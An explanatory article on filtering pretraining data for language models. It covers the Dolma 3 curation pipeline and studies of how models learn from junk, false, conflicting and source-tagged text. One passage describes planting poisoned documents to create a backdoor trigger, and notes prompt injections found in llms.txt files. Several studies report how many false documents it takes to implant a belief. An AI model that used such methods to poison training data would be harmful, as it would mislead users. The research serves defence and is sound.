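# Filtering and cleaning low-quality or poisoned pretraining data for language models

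## How training text is collected, and what counts as bad data

A large language model acquires most of its abilities during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large text collection. Most of the text comes from the public web, which contains leftover page elements, advertising, errors and sometimes passages that someone planted to change the model. Developers therefore clean the collection before training. They drop pages that fail set rules, remove copies, and score or rewrite what remains with auxiliary models, meaning any models that process training text for another model. Researchers study whether a model that learns only to predict text can tell bad text from good without such help, and how well the filters and cleaning methods work.

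### What next-token training measures

At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token t given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numerical weights, to lower L. If the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the tokens of a three-token text, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is the average, 1.39.

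Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In the example it is e^1.39, or 4, which means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Worthless text can have very high or very low perplexity. For tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the best achievable perplexity is 100,000 (a loss of 11.5). A long row of question marks has a perplexity close to 1, because a trained model predicts nearly all of them with almost no loss after the first few.

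Developers measure the compute used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 32 billion parameters that trains on 5.5 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^24 FLOP, or about 190 billion per token. Each token takes about the same compute whether it comes from a proof or a row of question marks, so even harmless junk uses compute that could have gone to better text.

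### From the crawl to the training set

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. Its monthly instalment for August 2026 contains 2.14 billion pages and 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content, collected in two weeks (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The sequence of steps that turns such crawls into a training set is called a curation pipeline.

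Few developers publish their training data in full. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is an exception, releasing its models together with the data used to train them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 built Dolma 3, the data collection for its Olmo 3 models, and reports how many documents were left after each step. The web part began with 104 crawls from mid-2013 to late 2024.

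| Stage of the web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

Text extraction separates the readable content of a page from its HTML code, and the choice of method affects the finished model. Common Crawl supplies its own extracted text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, compared that text with the output of two dedicated extraction tools under the same filtering rules. Models trained on either tool's output had an average benchmark score at least 2.5 points higher. Ai2 used one of the two tools, Resiliparse.

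The next rules don't require understanding the text. They remove addresses on blocklists of spam and adult sites, very short and very long documents, documents with too many symbols or too few letters, and documents that repeat themselves. Other rules delete single lines such as "items in cart". A small classifier then keeps only English. Together these steps discard about 85% of the documents, and the length limits alone discard 40% of the original pool. The whole pass cost about $11,300 in rented computing, while Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter model cost about $2.75 million at market prices.

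Deduplication removed most of the remaining documents, two thirds of which were exact copies of others. To find near-copies, the team broke each document into overlapping sequences of a few tokens and treated two documents as duplicates if they shared about 80% of their distinct sequences. It kept the most recently crawled version from each group. (A newer copy of a long article with one altered figure would therefore displace the correct original, which the paper does not discuss.) A last pass removed passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents, mostly headers and footers, which made up 14% of the remaining text.

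The team used models to assess the content only at this stage. One classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics. A quality classifier, a small model that scores how much a document resembles a chosen set of good documents, then ranked the documents within each topic. In the paper's example, the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. Deduplication had already removed the repetition found in the web data, and this step added repetition back for high-scoring documents.

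To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many very small models on different mixes, measured their loss on the correct answers to test questions, and chose the mix with the lowest predicted loss. Academic PDFs, program code, mathematical pages and encyclopedias went through separate pipelines. The finished mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. The 7-billion-parameter model trained for one epoch, or one full pass over the mix, and the larger model trained for slightly less, though a top-scoring page could appear several times within a pass.

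About one crawled document in eighty contributed to the final mix, but no step in the web pipeline checks a document's claims against a reference or looks for text planted to influence a model. Blocklists and spam rules may catch some planted text by accident.

### Four kinds of bad data

Junk is text with little or no usable content, such as random strings, shuffled words or page debris. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) searched ten large collections for their most frequent ten-token sequences and found mostly junk. In C4, a cleaned 2019 crawl that Google used to train its T5 model, a run of ten question marks occurs 9 million times. The Pile, another widely used collection, contains 7,533 documents made up only of spacing characters. These collections are several years old, and the newer Dolma 3 has rules that target such patterns. Junk is the easiest kind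 of bad data to remove because it can usually be recognized by its form.

Low-value text, such as three paragraphs of praise that would fit any hotel, is readable and may be accurate, but a model gains little from it. Which text counts as low-value depends on what the developer wants. Ettinger and colleagues tuned their data mix separately for question answering, mathematics and coding, and got a different mix each time. Filters for low-value text can also remove text worth keeping. *A Review of the Challenges with Massive Web-mined Corpora* (Perełkiewicz and Poświata, 2024) cites an audit of C4, which found that its filters had removed too much text about medicine and sexual orientation, and too much writing in African American English.

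Well-written text can be false. Perełkiewicz and Poświata point to machine-translated pages, which are common in the non-English part of Common Crawl and often contain wrong dates, names, prices and exchange rates. Checking spelling and grammar does not catch these errors, and a quality classifier that favours clear explanations may give a clear but false one a high score. It also matters whether the errors are random or consistent, because a model can learn to predict a consistent error, meaning a falsehood that follows one rule or recurs in one form. A translation program produces such an error when it garbles a certain date format the same way every time.

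A poisoned document is one planted in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker might publish pages on which a rare phrase is always followed by gibberish, hoping that the model will produce gibberish whenever a user types the phrase and behave normally otherwise. Behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase is present is called a backdoor, and a small number of documents can be enough to create one. Web crawls do collect text written to manipulate language models. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files, in which site owners describe their sites for language models, from its July 2026 crawl. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take over a model that reads them. These are more likely aimed at assistants browsing the site than at training.

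The categories overlap, since a poisoned document may consist of false statements or junk, but a filter would have to check something different for each. Junk can usually be identified from the text alone. Whether a document has low value depends on what the model is for, and recognizing a false statement requires knowledge of the world. Poison is the hardest to define from the text alone, because a planted document may contain nothing false and matter only through its effect on the model.

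### Three meanings of "detect"

Claims that a model "detects" bad data can mean three different things, and the experiments that would support them differ too.

The weakest claim is that the model predicts bad text differently. The probabilities it assigns to answers change when the same question follows a passage from an unreliable source instead of a reliable one. Anyone with access to those probabilities can measure the change.

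A stronger claim is that the model learns less from bad text. To test this, a researcher trains one model with the bad documents and one without, then asks both the same questions in a neutral setting. If both models give the same answers, the one trained on the bad documents has in effect discounted them. This test can mislead when the bad documents are random strings. A model may learn nothing general from them simply because they contain no pattern, whether or not it detects that they are bad.

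A model that could report bad text would be most useful to developers, who could then remove the text or trace its source. They can test such a model by comparing the documents it flags with a list of documents known to be bad. A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, is poorly suited to this task. When asked whether the preceding article is accurate, it continues the text the way web pages usually do after such a question. Its internal state may still differ between good and bad documents, but someone has to build a tool to detect the difference.

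A model that passes one of these tests may fail the others. For example, it can tell two sources apart and still repeat the errors of both.

### Why the objective favours recognising bad text but not rejecting it

Fix a context c, and let q be the frequencies with which the possible next tokens follow c in the training data. The model's average loss after c is then

H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where H(q), the entropy, measures how variable the data are after c, and KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities p are from q. The model cannot change the first term. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The best predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data, and truth does not enter the formula.

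A model can predict text more accurately if it distinguishes between sources. If unreliable pages have a recognisable style, a model that detects it can match how often each continuation appears in reliable and in unreliable pages more closely than a model that treats all pages alike.

Suppose that 90% of the documents on some question come from a source that always gives the right answer, and 10% from a source that always gives the same wrong one. A stylistic cue, say a headline in capitals, occurs in 5% of the documents from the right source and 80% of those from the wrong source. Before any cue, the best predictor gives the wrong answer a probability of 10%. After the cue, Bayes' rule gives

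(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.080 / 0.125 = 0.64

The probability of the wrong answer rises to 64% in documents with the cue and falls to 0.020/0.875, or about 2.3%, in documents without it. The predictor reproduces the bad source's error because it has detected that source.

A preferable predictor would detect the cue just as well but not use it, giving the wrong answer a probability of 2.3% in every context. The loss on the answer shows why training works against such a predictor.

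| Predictor | Wrong answer after the cue | Wrong answer without the cue | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cue | 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| Uses the cue to predict the answer | 64% | 2.3% | 0.177 |
| Recognises the cue but rejects the error | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.399 |

Using the cue nearly halves the loss. Rejecting the error makes the loss higher than if the predictor had never learned the cue, because one document in eight carries the cue and most of those contain the wrong answer.

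If the model answers in proportion to its probabilities, a user whose question has no trace of the unreliable style gets the wrong answer 2.3% of the time instead of 10%. Recognizing the style confines most of the error to contexts that resemble its source, so from the outside the model seems to have learned less from the bad text. This protection fails when a prompt happens to share the style. If the unreliable source wrote exactly like the reliable one, the error rate would stay at 10% in every context.

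The 64% also depends on the unreliable source always giving the same wrong answer. If its errors were spread evenly over ten wrong answers, then even after the cue each would have a probability of only 6.4%, and the right answer, at 36%, would be the most probable.

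## When the same question is answered correctly and incorrectly in the training data

If half the documents answer a question correctly, half answer it wrongly, and nothing else in the text distinguishes the two, the best predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, whether the wrong answers are identical or all different. But real models only approximate the best predictor, and they may learn a general rule more easily than a list of exceptions. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether this gives correct answers an advantage. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

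The main training set has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, written out as short derivations in English. Correct and wrong solutions have the same format, with no source label to tell them apart. In one version, the errors are random. A derivation that should end in 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11, and the next wrong solution might have an unrelated error. In the other version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c where the correct expansion is ab + ac. The models follow the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and have between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters. Krestnikov trained four models for each combination of size and error type, each with a different random seed.

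### Why comparing two answers misleads

The usual test takes one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem and counts how often the model gives the correct one the higher probability. That count can be high even when the model has no preference for answering correctly. Suppose half the answers in the training data are correct, and the wrong half is split evenly among ten forms. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong form 0.05. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as the wrong one in every comparison, although the model is as likely to answer wrongly as correctly. Making the errors more varied will raise the score without changing the probability of the correct answer.

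Krestnikov removes the effect by adding up all the wrong answers:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ))

Each P is the probability of a whole solution given the problem. The sum covers every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written for that problem, 12 on average. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%, while a comparison with a single wrong answer gives 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%. Because each problem occurs once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, a model that reproduces the training frequencies scores 50% however many wrong answers are possible. A share above 50% counts as a preference for the correct answer, where "preference" means only extra probability.

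### Random errors and a consistent false rule

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs the correct answer wins | Random errors: share against the one error in the data | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
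| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors are random, a model with 86 million parameters assigns 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer, 9 points more than chance. The margin over chance is 27.6 points when the correct answer is compared with the one error in the training data, and 37.4 points when pairs are counted instead.

The smaller models win 72% to 89% of their pairs but show no preference on the summed share. Their shares fall so far below 50% partly because small models give some probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training. Krestnikov estimated this effect by training models on arithmetic problems with no errors, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, so the measure could miss a modest preference in the smallest models.

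When the false solutions follow a consistent rule, the correct answer never scores above 50%. The scores are slightly below 50% because the false solutions are about half a token shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct answer scored 49.3% with the largest model. That model gives the true and false rules about the same probability, as the loss formula predicts.

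A second training set, in which each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution but never both, gave almost the same results at 86 million parameters: 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against the consistent rule. Adding more random errors lowers the correct answer's share of the probability, but not to the level that frequency alone would give. With two wrong solutions for every correct one, the share was 44.9%, compared with 33.3% from frequency alone. With four, it was 36.1%, compared with 20%, and the wrong answers together held nearly two thirds of the probability.

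Users see a model's answer but not its probabilities, so it helps when errors are split among different wrong answers, because this can leave the correct answer the most probable. Krestnikov tested the models on 500 problems, always taking the most probable next token. The largest models solved 52.8% of them after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the consistent rule.

*Transcendence* (2024) had already used this effect to explain how a model can outperform the experts it learned from. At a low sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable outputs more often, the model behaves like a majority vote among noisy experts. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), the model can outperform the experts this way only if their errors are uncorrelated. A consistent false rule violates that condition because every wrong vote goes to the same answer.

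### When the model can learn which error comes next

Errors that follow a consistent rule differ from random errors in that each problem has only one possible wrong answer and the model can predict it. Krestnikov tried to separate these two differences by keeping the same list of possible wrong answers, about 17.5 per problem, and changing only the method of choosing one for the training data.

In the learnable version, the wrong result is the true product plus one of ten fixed offsets. One digit of the problem determines which offset applies, so a model that learns this pattern can predict the error. In another version, a fixed rule selects the offset using all the numbers in the problem together, but no model learned that rule. These models use the architecture of Qwen3, a more recent open model family, and Krestnikov tested them on problems that were not in the training data. The table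 gives the share of the correct answer among solutions of equal length.

| How the data choose the error | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By all the numbers in the problem (never learned) | 56.1% | 54.8% | – | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| One false rule, one possible wrong answer | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
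| By one digit of the problem (learnable) | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The pattern hardly changes over a sevenfold range of sizes. A fixed rule that the model cannot learn has the same effect as random choice, so the effect depends on whether the model can predict the error. When two or three digits determine the choice, the rule is harder to learn and the share returns to about 49%.

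At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still has 65.1% of the probability shared between it and the error that the pattern selects, so it would be too strong to conclude that a learnable error beats the truth. A rough calculation from these averages gives the selected error about a quarter of the total probability and the other wrong answers about a third. The correct answer's share of the total could therefore be below 50% because the model's predictions are less certain, not because it has moved towards the false system. The saved outputs are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The random and learnable training sets also contain different problems, and the models above 474 million parameters come from only one or two training runs per condition.

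### The description-length explanation

The title of the paper refers to an explanation in terms of compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, because a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. The principle of minimum description length says that the best account of some data is the one that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the account itself and whatever it leaves unexplained. For a training set with two kinds of answers, the total is

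bits for the true rules + bits for the false rules + bits to mark which answers come from which + bits for the answers, given the rules

The true rules are short and produce the correct answers to all 5,000 problems. Random errors follow no rule and have to be stored one by one, so a learner with limited capacity should favour the correct answers. A consistent false rule takes about as many bits to store as the true one, so the learner should favour neither. The results at 86 million parameters fit both predictions.

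The explanation also implies that a model should discount a false system more heavily the more bits it takes to describe. Krestnikov built two experiments to test this. One replaced the single false rule with several, assigned to problems at random, which adds bits for recording the assignments. The correct answer won 47% of pairs against one rule, 79% against two and 90% against ten. This rise was the main evidence for the compression account in the first version of the paper. But the summed share on the same models was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten, so the rise in pairs won came from splitting the wrong answers among several rules.

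The other experiment used a single false rule that required the model to memorise a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 offsets. At 86 million parameters, the share measured against the one error in the data rose steadily with the size of the table, from 55.6% to 71.8%. Measured against all the errors the rule could produce, the share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. A model that has not memorised the table spreads its probability over the entries, so any single entry gets little probability compared with the correct answer. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows with description length, and now treats compression as an interpretation rather than a mechanism the experiments measured.

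One result does not fit the contrast between random and consistent errors. The one-entry table is a consistent rule with a single wrong answer, yet the correct answer scored 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the derivation correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. In a further variant, the problems with a false rule also contained checks that draw on another area of mathematics, and the correct answer won 60% to 71% of pairs. The paper reports only the pair count for this variant, which would be worth following up because real falsehoods often conflict with other things a model has learned.

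The work is a preprint by a single author, who corrected several of its main claims in a later revision. That revision is careful, and the code and the results of individual runs are public, but the largest models have only about 3 billion parameters and were trained only on synthetic mathematics. The advantage over random errors may also depend on the architecture. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters scored 51.2%, while a Qwen3-style model of the same size scored 56.8% on the same test.

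### Conflicting facts in ordinary text

Krestnikov also trained models on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with altered names. When the changes were consistent, with every "France" becoming "Japan" and every "Paris" becoming "Tokyo", the models favoured the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not discount the false version. Random substitutions are much harder to score. Even in paragraphs with a single altered name, there were about 2,760 possible wrong names, and a model that had seen only the true paragraphs put just 5.6% of the summed probability on the correct name. The preference for truth over random errors therefore has no usable test in ordinary text. The independent studies below don't provide one, as they mostly set one fixed falsehood against one truth.

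The experiments in *Formality is Favored* bear on the even split between consistent alternatives. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote two conflicting sets of biographies for 1,000 fictional people and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on both. Each version appeared in five biographies. When one version was in newspaper style and the other in the style of a scientific report, the model gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 50.3% of cases. Each version had only one rival, so this figure cannot be distorted by probability being split among several rivals. The balance shifted when the styles differed in formality, which shows that the even split depends on the two versions being alike in other respects.

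The inner layers of a model trained on conflicting answers partly show what it stores. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies in which 1,000 fictional people each had two different universities or employers. They also trained the same models on a copy of the data with one of the two versions removed. They then read off the prediction that each layer would make if it were the last. Both versions of GPT-2 XL grew more certain through the middle layers. From layer 40 onward, the one trained on clean data became almost fully certain, while the entropy of the other's predictions rose towards 1. If the unit is bits, that is an even choice between two answers. The other three models followed the same pattern. Training on the conflicting data had left both answers available.

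More pretraining does not reliably teach a model to separate truth from plausibility. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this by prompting a model with claims that are as true or false as they sound, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge common misconceptions and claims that sound wrong but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judged claims by how plausible they sound would fail this test. Performance rose and fell during pretraining instead of improving steadily.

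### How repetition changes the balance

If consistent alternatives split the probability according to their frequency, repeating a falsehood often enough should make a model favour it. Krestnikov tested this with the smallest model, which has 3.5 million parameters. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs. At 70% it did so in 85% of pairs, and at 80% in 90%. The splitting problem does not affect these figures, because the rule allows only one wrong answer. But they do not show how much probability the model gave the false answer, since a model that matched the frequencies perfectly would favour the majority answer in every pair, even if the majority were only 51%.

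Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, ran a similar test on models that already gave the correct answers. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-known facts, written in styles such as news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. Each fact had one fixed false version, such as hockey players hitting a ball instead of a puck.

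When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when 90% or all of them were. (The abstract gives the 55% figure for all proportions from half upward, which the results section does not support.) Typically 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. Excluding these, the false version's share of answers in these three cases was roughly 10%, 43% and 80–90%, close to its share of the training text. The models' earlier knowledge gave the truth only a small advantage. But the training text contained only these facts, so the false claims were far more concentrated than they would be in a web crawl.

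In a large collection, the absolute number of documents also matters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, even without a competing version. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted 8% of false facts after one document about each, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a false fact typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens, and implausible claims needed more. The two studies measured belief differently, so their figures do not give a common threshold. For the more plausible false facts, a smaller set of documents repeated many times often worked as well as a large varied one. Deduplication would remove such copies but leave most paraphrases of the same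 claim.

A model that repeats a falsehood may still not use it to answer other questions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models with up to 48 billion parameters on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 for each altered fact. When completing a sentence about the capital, the models favoured the false answer over the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. They then asked each model yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four cities, and used a fixed rule to pick a city from the answers. This picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after the same training with true statements. Conversely, after 500 statements, two small models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but some picks for those countries moved to the false one.

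Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various offences and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. They trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages with the false claim, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, and then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Models also reported arson arrests after training on posts that gave the correct number, 24, but kept the original wording about arrests. A filter that checked only the figures would have passed those posts.

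## Whether a model learns which sources to rely on

In most of these experiments, nothing in the text showed which of two conflicting versions was reliable. Web documents often carry such clues, for example a house style or a web address. A model can use them to predict what each source will claim, as in the earlier example of two sources with different headlines, but it then reproduces the bad source's errors when it writes in that source's style. It would be better protected if the clues also reduced how much a new claim from a source with a poor record influenced its later answers.

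### Random tags in place of sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave the first controlled demonstration of this effect. They took Pythia-2.8B, an open pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a small, specialised dataset about 4,000 famous people. The dataset had six questions about each person, such as when they were born and what they did. The questions used a random alias in place of each name, and separate statements linked the aliases to the names. For example, in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source, and the rest means that xyz is Cleopatra.

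The first training stage used these statements and questions and answers about the same aliases. The answers always fitted the named person when the statement had one tag, and never did when it had the other. For example, the answers correctly described xyz as a queen. But a statement with the unreliable tag might link abc to Socrates while the answers described someone who lived in the UK. Statements and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them through the alias. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn which was reliable only from whether the answers fitted the statements.

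The second stage contained only statements about new aliases. A third had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable tag, and a third had a tag the model had never seen. The researchers then asked the model questions about these aliases and counted an answer as correct if it was true of the person in the statement. The model did better on aliases introduced under the reliable tag than on those introduced under the unreliable one. Treating the tags differently could not have lowered the loss in the second stage, because that stage had no questions to answer. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text, an effect the paper calls implicit meta-learning.

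The paper calls the differences "small but significant" and plots them but does not state their size in the text. The gap was wider when the model was asked directly for the name behind an alias, although fewer of those answers were correct overall. The training loss on the statements was almost identical for the two tags, so a developer could not have told from the loss that the model was learning less from statements with one of the tags.

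Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This is partly because the task requires background knowledge. A model that doesn't know where Socrates lived cannot tell that the answers contradict the statement. LLaMA-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models also showed the effect, but on a harder dataset about books and films, only the largest GPT-Neo model did. The effect disappeared when the alias came after the name, as in "qwerty Cleopatra xyz".

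One result casts some doubt on the idea that the model had learned to rely on the good source. When asked directly for the names, it did better on aliases under the reliable tag than on those under the unreliable one, but better still on those under the unseen tag. The researchers could not explain this. When they trained on the data from both stages at once, the model did best on aliases under the reliable tag. This combined training is closer to pretraining, which mixes documents from all sources, but the mixing also makes it harder to isolate a change in how the model learns.

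### How a tag could change what the model learns

The proposed mechanism concerns gradients. The gradient of a training example tells the training program which way to change each parameter to affect the loss on that example. If the gradients of a statement and of the questions about it point in similar directions, a training step on the statement also improves the answers. The researchers measured this as

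alignment = average of cos(∇statement, ∇question)

where ∇ stands for the gradient and the average runs over all aliases and their questions. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After the first stage, they computed the alignment for new aliases on which the model had not yet trained. It was higher under the reliable tag. On this account, a step on a statement with the reliable tag carries over to the answers, and a step on one with the unreliable tag carries over less.

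The cause of the alignment is less clear. Earlier theory holds that training on small random batches favours parameters for which the examples' gradients agree. The effect did weaken with larger batches and almost vanished when each step used the whole dataset, but accuracy also fell on all the data, so this test does not isolate the cause. Another measure, the squared distance between gradients, showed no difference or a difference in the opposite direction, probably because the gradients under the reliable tag were larger.

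Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the model looks up the source when it answers, by training a simple classifier to read the tag of an alias's statement from the model's internal activity during a question. The classifier failed with the standard word order, so the model probably does not retrieve the tag at that point. A model can apparently learn less from a source without keeping a record that a developer could use to trace a wrong answer back to that source.

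### A label on useful text among junk

The tags in that experiment showed whether a statement agreed with other training data. A label can also help a model when it marks facts that recur. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of biographical information each model stored. With no junk in the training data, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times and about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 times.

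They then added junk until it made up seven eighths of the tokens. The junk was biographies in the same form, drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people. Each person in the pool appeared less than once on average, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. In some runs, a special token marked the start of every useful biography. The table converts the reported losses into the share of capacity that remained, relative to 100 exposures without junk.

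| Times the model saw each useful fact | Capacity left, no label | Capacity left, label on useful text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 50% |
| 300 | 33% | 100% |
| 600 | 67% | – |
| 1,000 | 77% | – |

With 100 exposures, junk cut the capacity by a factor of 20, and the label reduced that loss to a factor of 2. With 300 exposures, the label eliminated the loss. The lower rows understate the loss in the unlabelled runs because the baseline is still 100 exposures. The last row is a loss of roughly 60% compared with the 2 bits that a model reaches after 1,000 exposures without junk. That run also took 80 times as much training as the baseline.

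Allen-Zhu and Li compare the label to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge. The benefit is unlikely to come from differences in tuning, because Allen-Zhu and Li tried more training settings for the unlabelled runs than for the labelled ones.

But all the people were invented, so the junk was no less true than the useful text. It was useless because its facts did not recur. When the junk repeated the biographies of the same 1,000 people, it did no harm even without a label. The results therefore support labelling as a remedy for large amounts of one-off detail, such as product serial numbers. A false claim repeated on thousands of pages would count as learnable knowledge in this experiment, and a label might help the model store it.

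### Web addresses in pretraining

Web crawls record the address of every page, which could serve as a label for the source, but developers usually discard it before training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model did not train to predict the domain name. They left out the domain names for the last 10% of training to prepare the model for prompts without them.

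In a test on filtered web data from the DataComp-LM project, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after training on 160 billion tokens with web addresses included. Standard training on the same number of tokens gave 55.7%, and it took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so including the addresses saved a third of the data. Filtering the data again for quality raised the standard model's average only to 56.0%, but the data had already been through the same filter once.

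The model learned to associate web addresses with different kinds of text. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address also made the model's output less toxic. These results don't show that the model learned less from 4chan during training.

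Gao and colleagues also replaced each address with a random string, the same one for every page of a site, and got the same 56.7%, so the result did not depend on the meaning of the names. The model could still have learned which sites are reliable, because the tags in the fine-tuning experiment were random too, but grouping related documents could be enough to explain the result. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well, at 56.6%, although they identify no source. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may give priority to useful sources, or may only organise what it learns better, without distinguishing sources by quality. Their experiments do not separate these explanations, and each condition has only one training run.

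Later work partly reproduced the gain. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They put full addresses on 90% of the documents and mixed the unlabelled 10% in throughout training. Training with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched standard training on 100 billion. The advantage appeared when the prompt included five worked examples (an average of 47.8%, against 46.7% for standard training), but almost vanished without examples (46.9% against 46.7%). They found no gain with the earlier recipe, which puts all the unlabelled text at the end. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain the discrepancy.

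Quality scores did not help in this study, which is surprising if the addresses work by indicating which pages are good. Adding the scores to the addresses cancelled the addresses' benefit, with an average of 46.1%. But the scores were coarse, with only three possible values, because FineWeb-Edu had already dropped pages that scored below 3 out of 5.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests with finer labels. Their quality score ran from 25 to 50, and a language model wrote the topic and format labels freely instead of choosing from a fixed list. The table gives the average over nine benchmarks after 100 billion training tokens, with five examples in the prompt.

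| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6% |
| Fine quality score | 47.3% |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7% |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3% |
| Five blank tokens | 47.1% |

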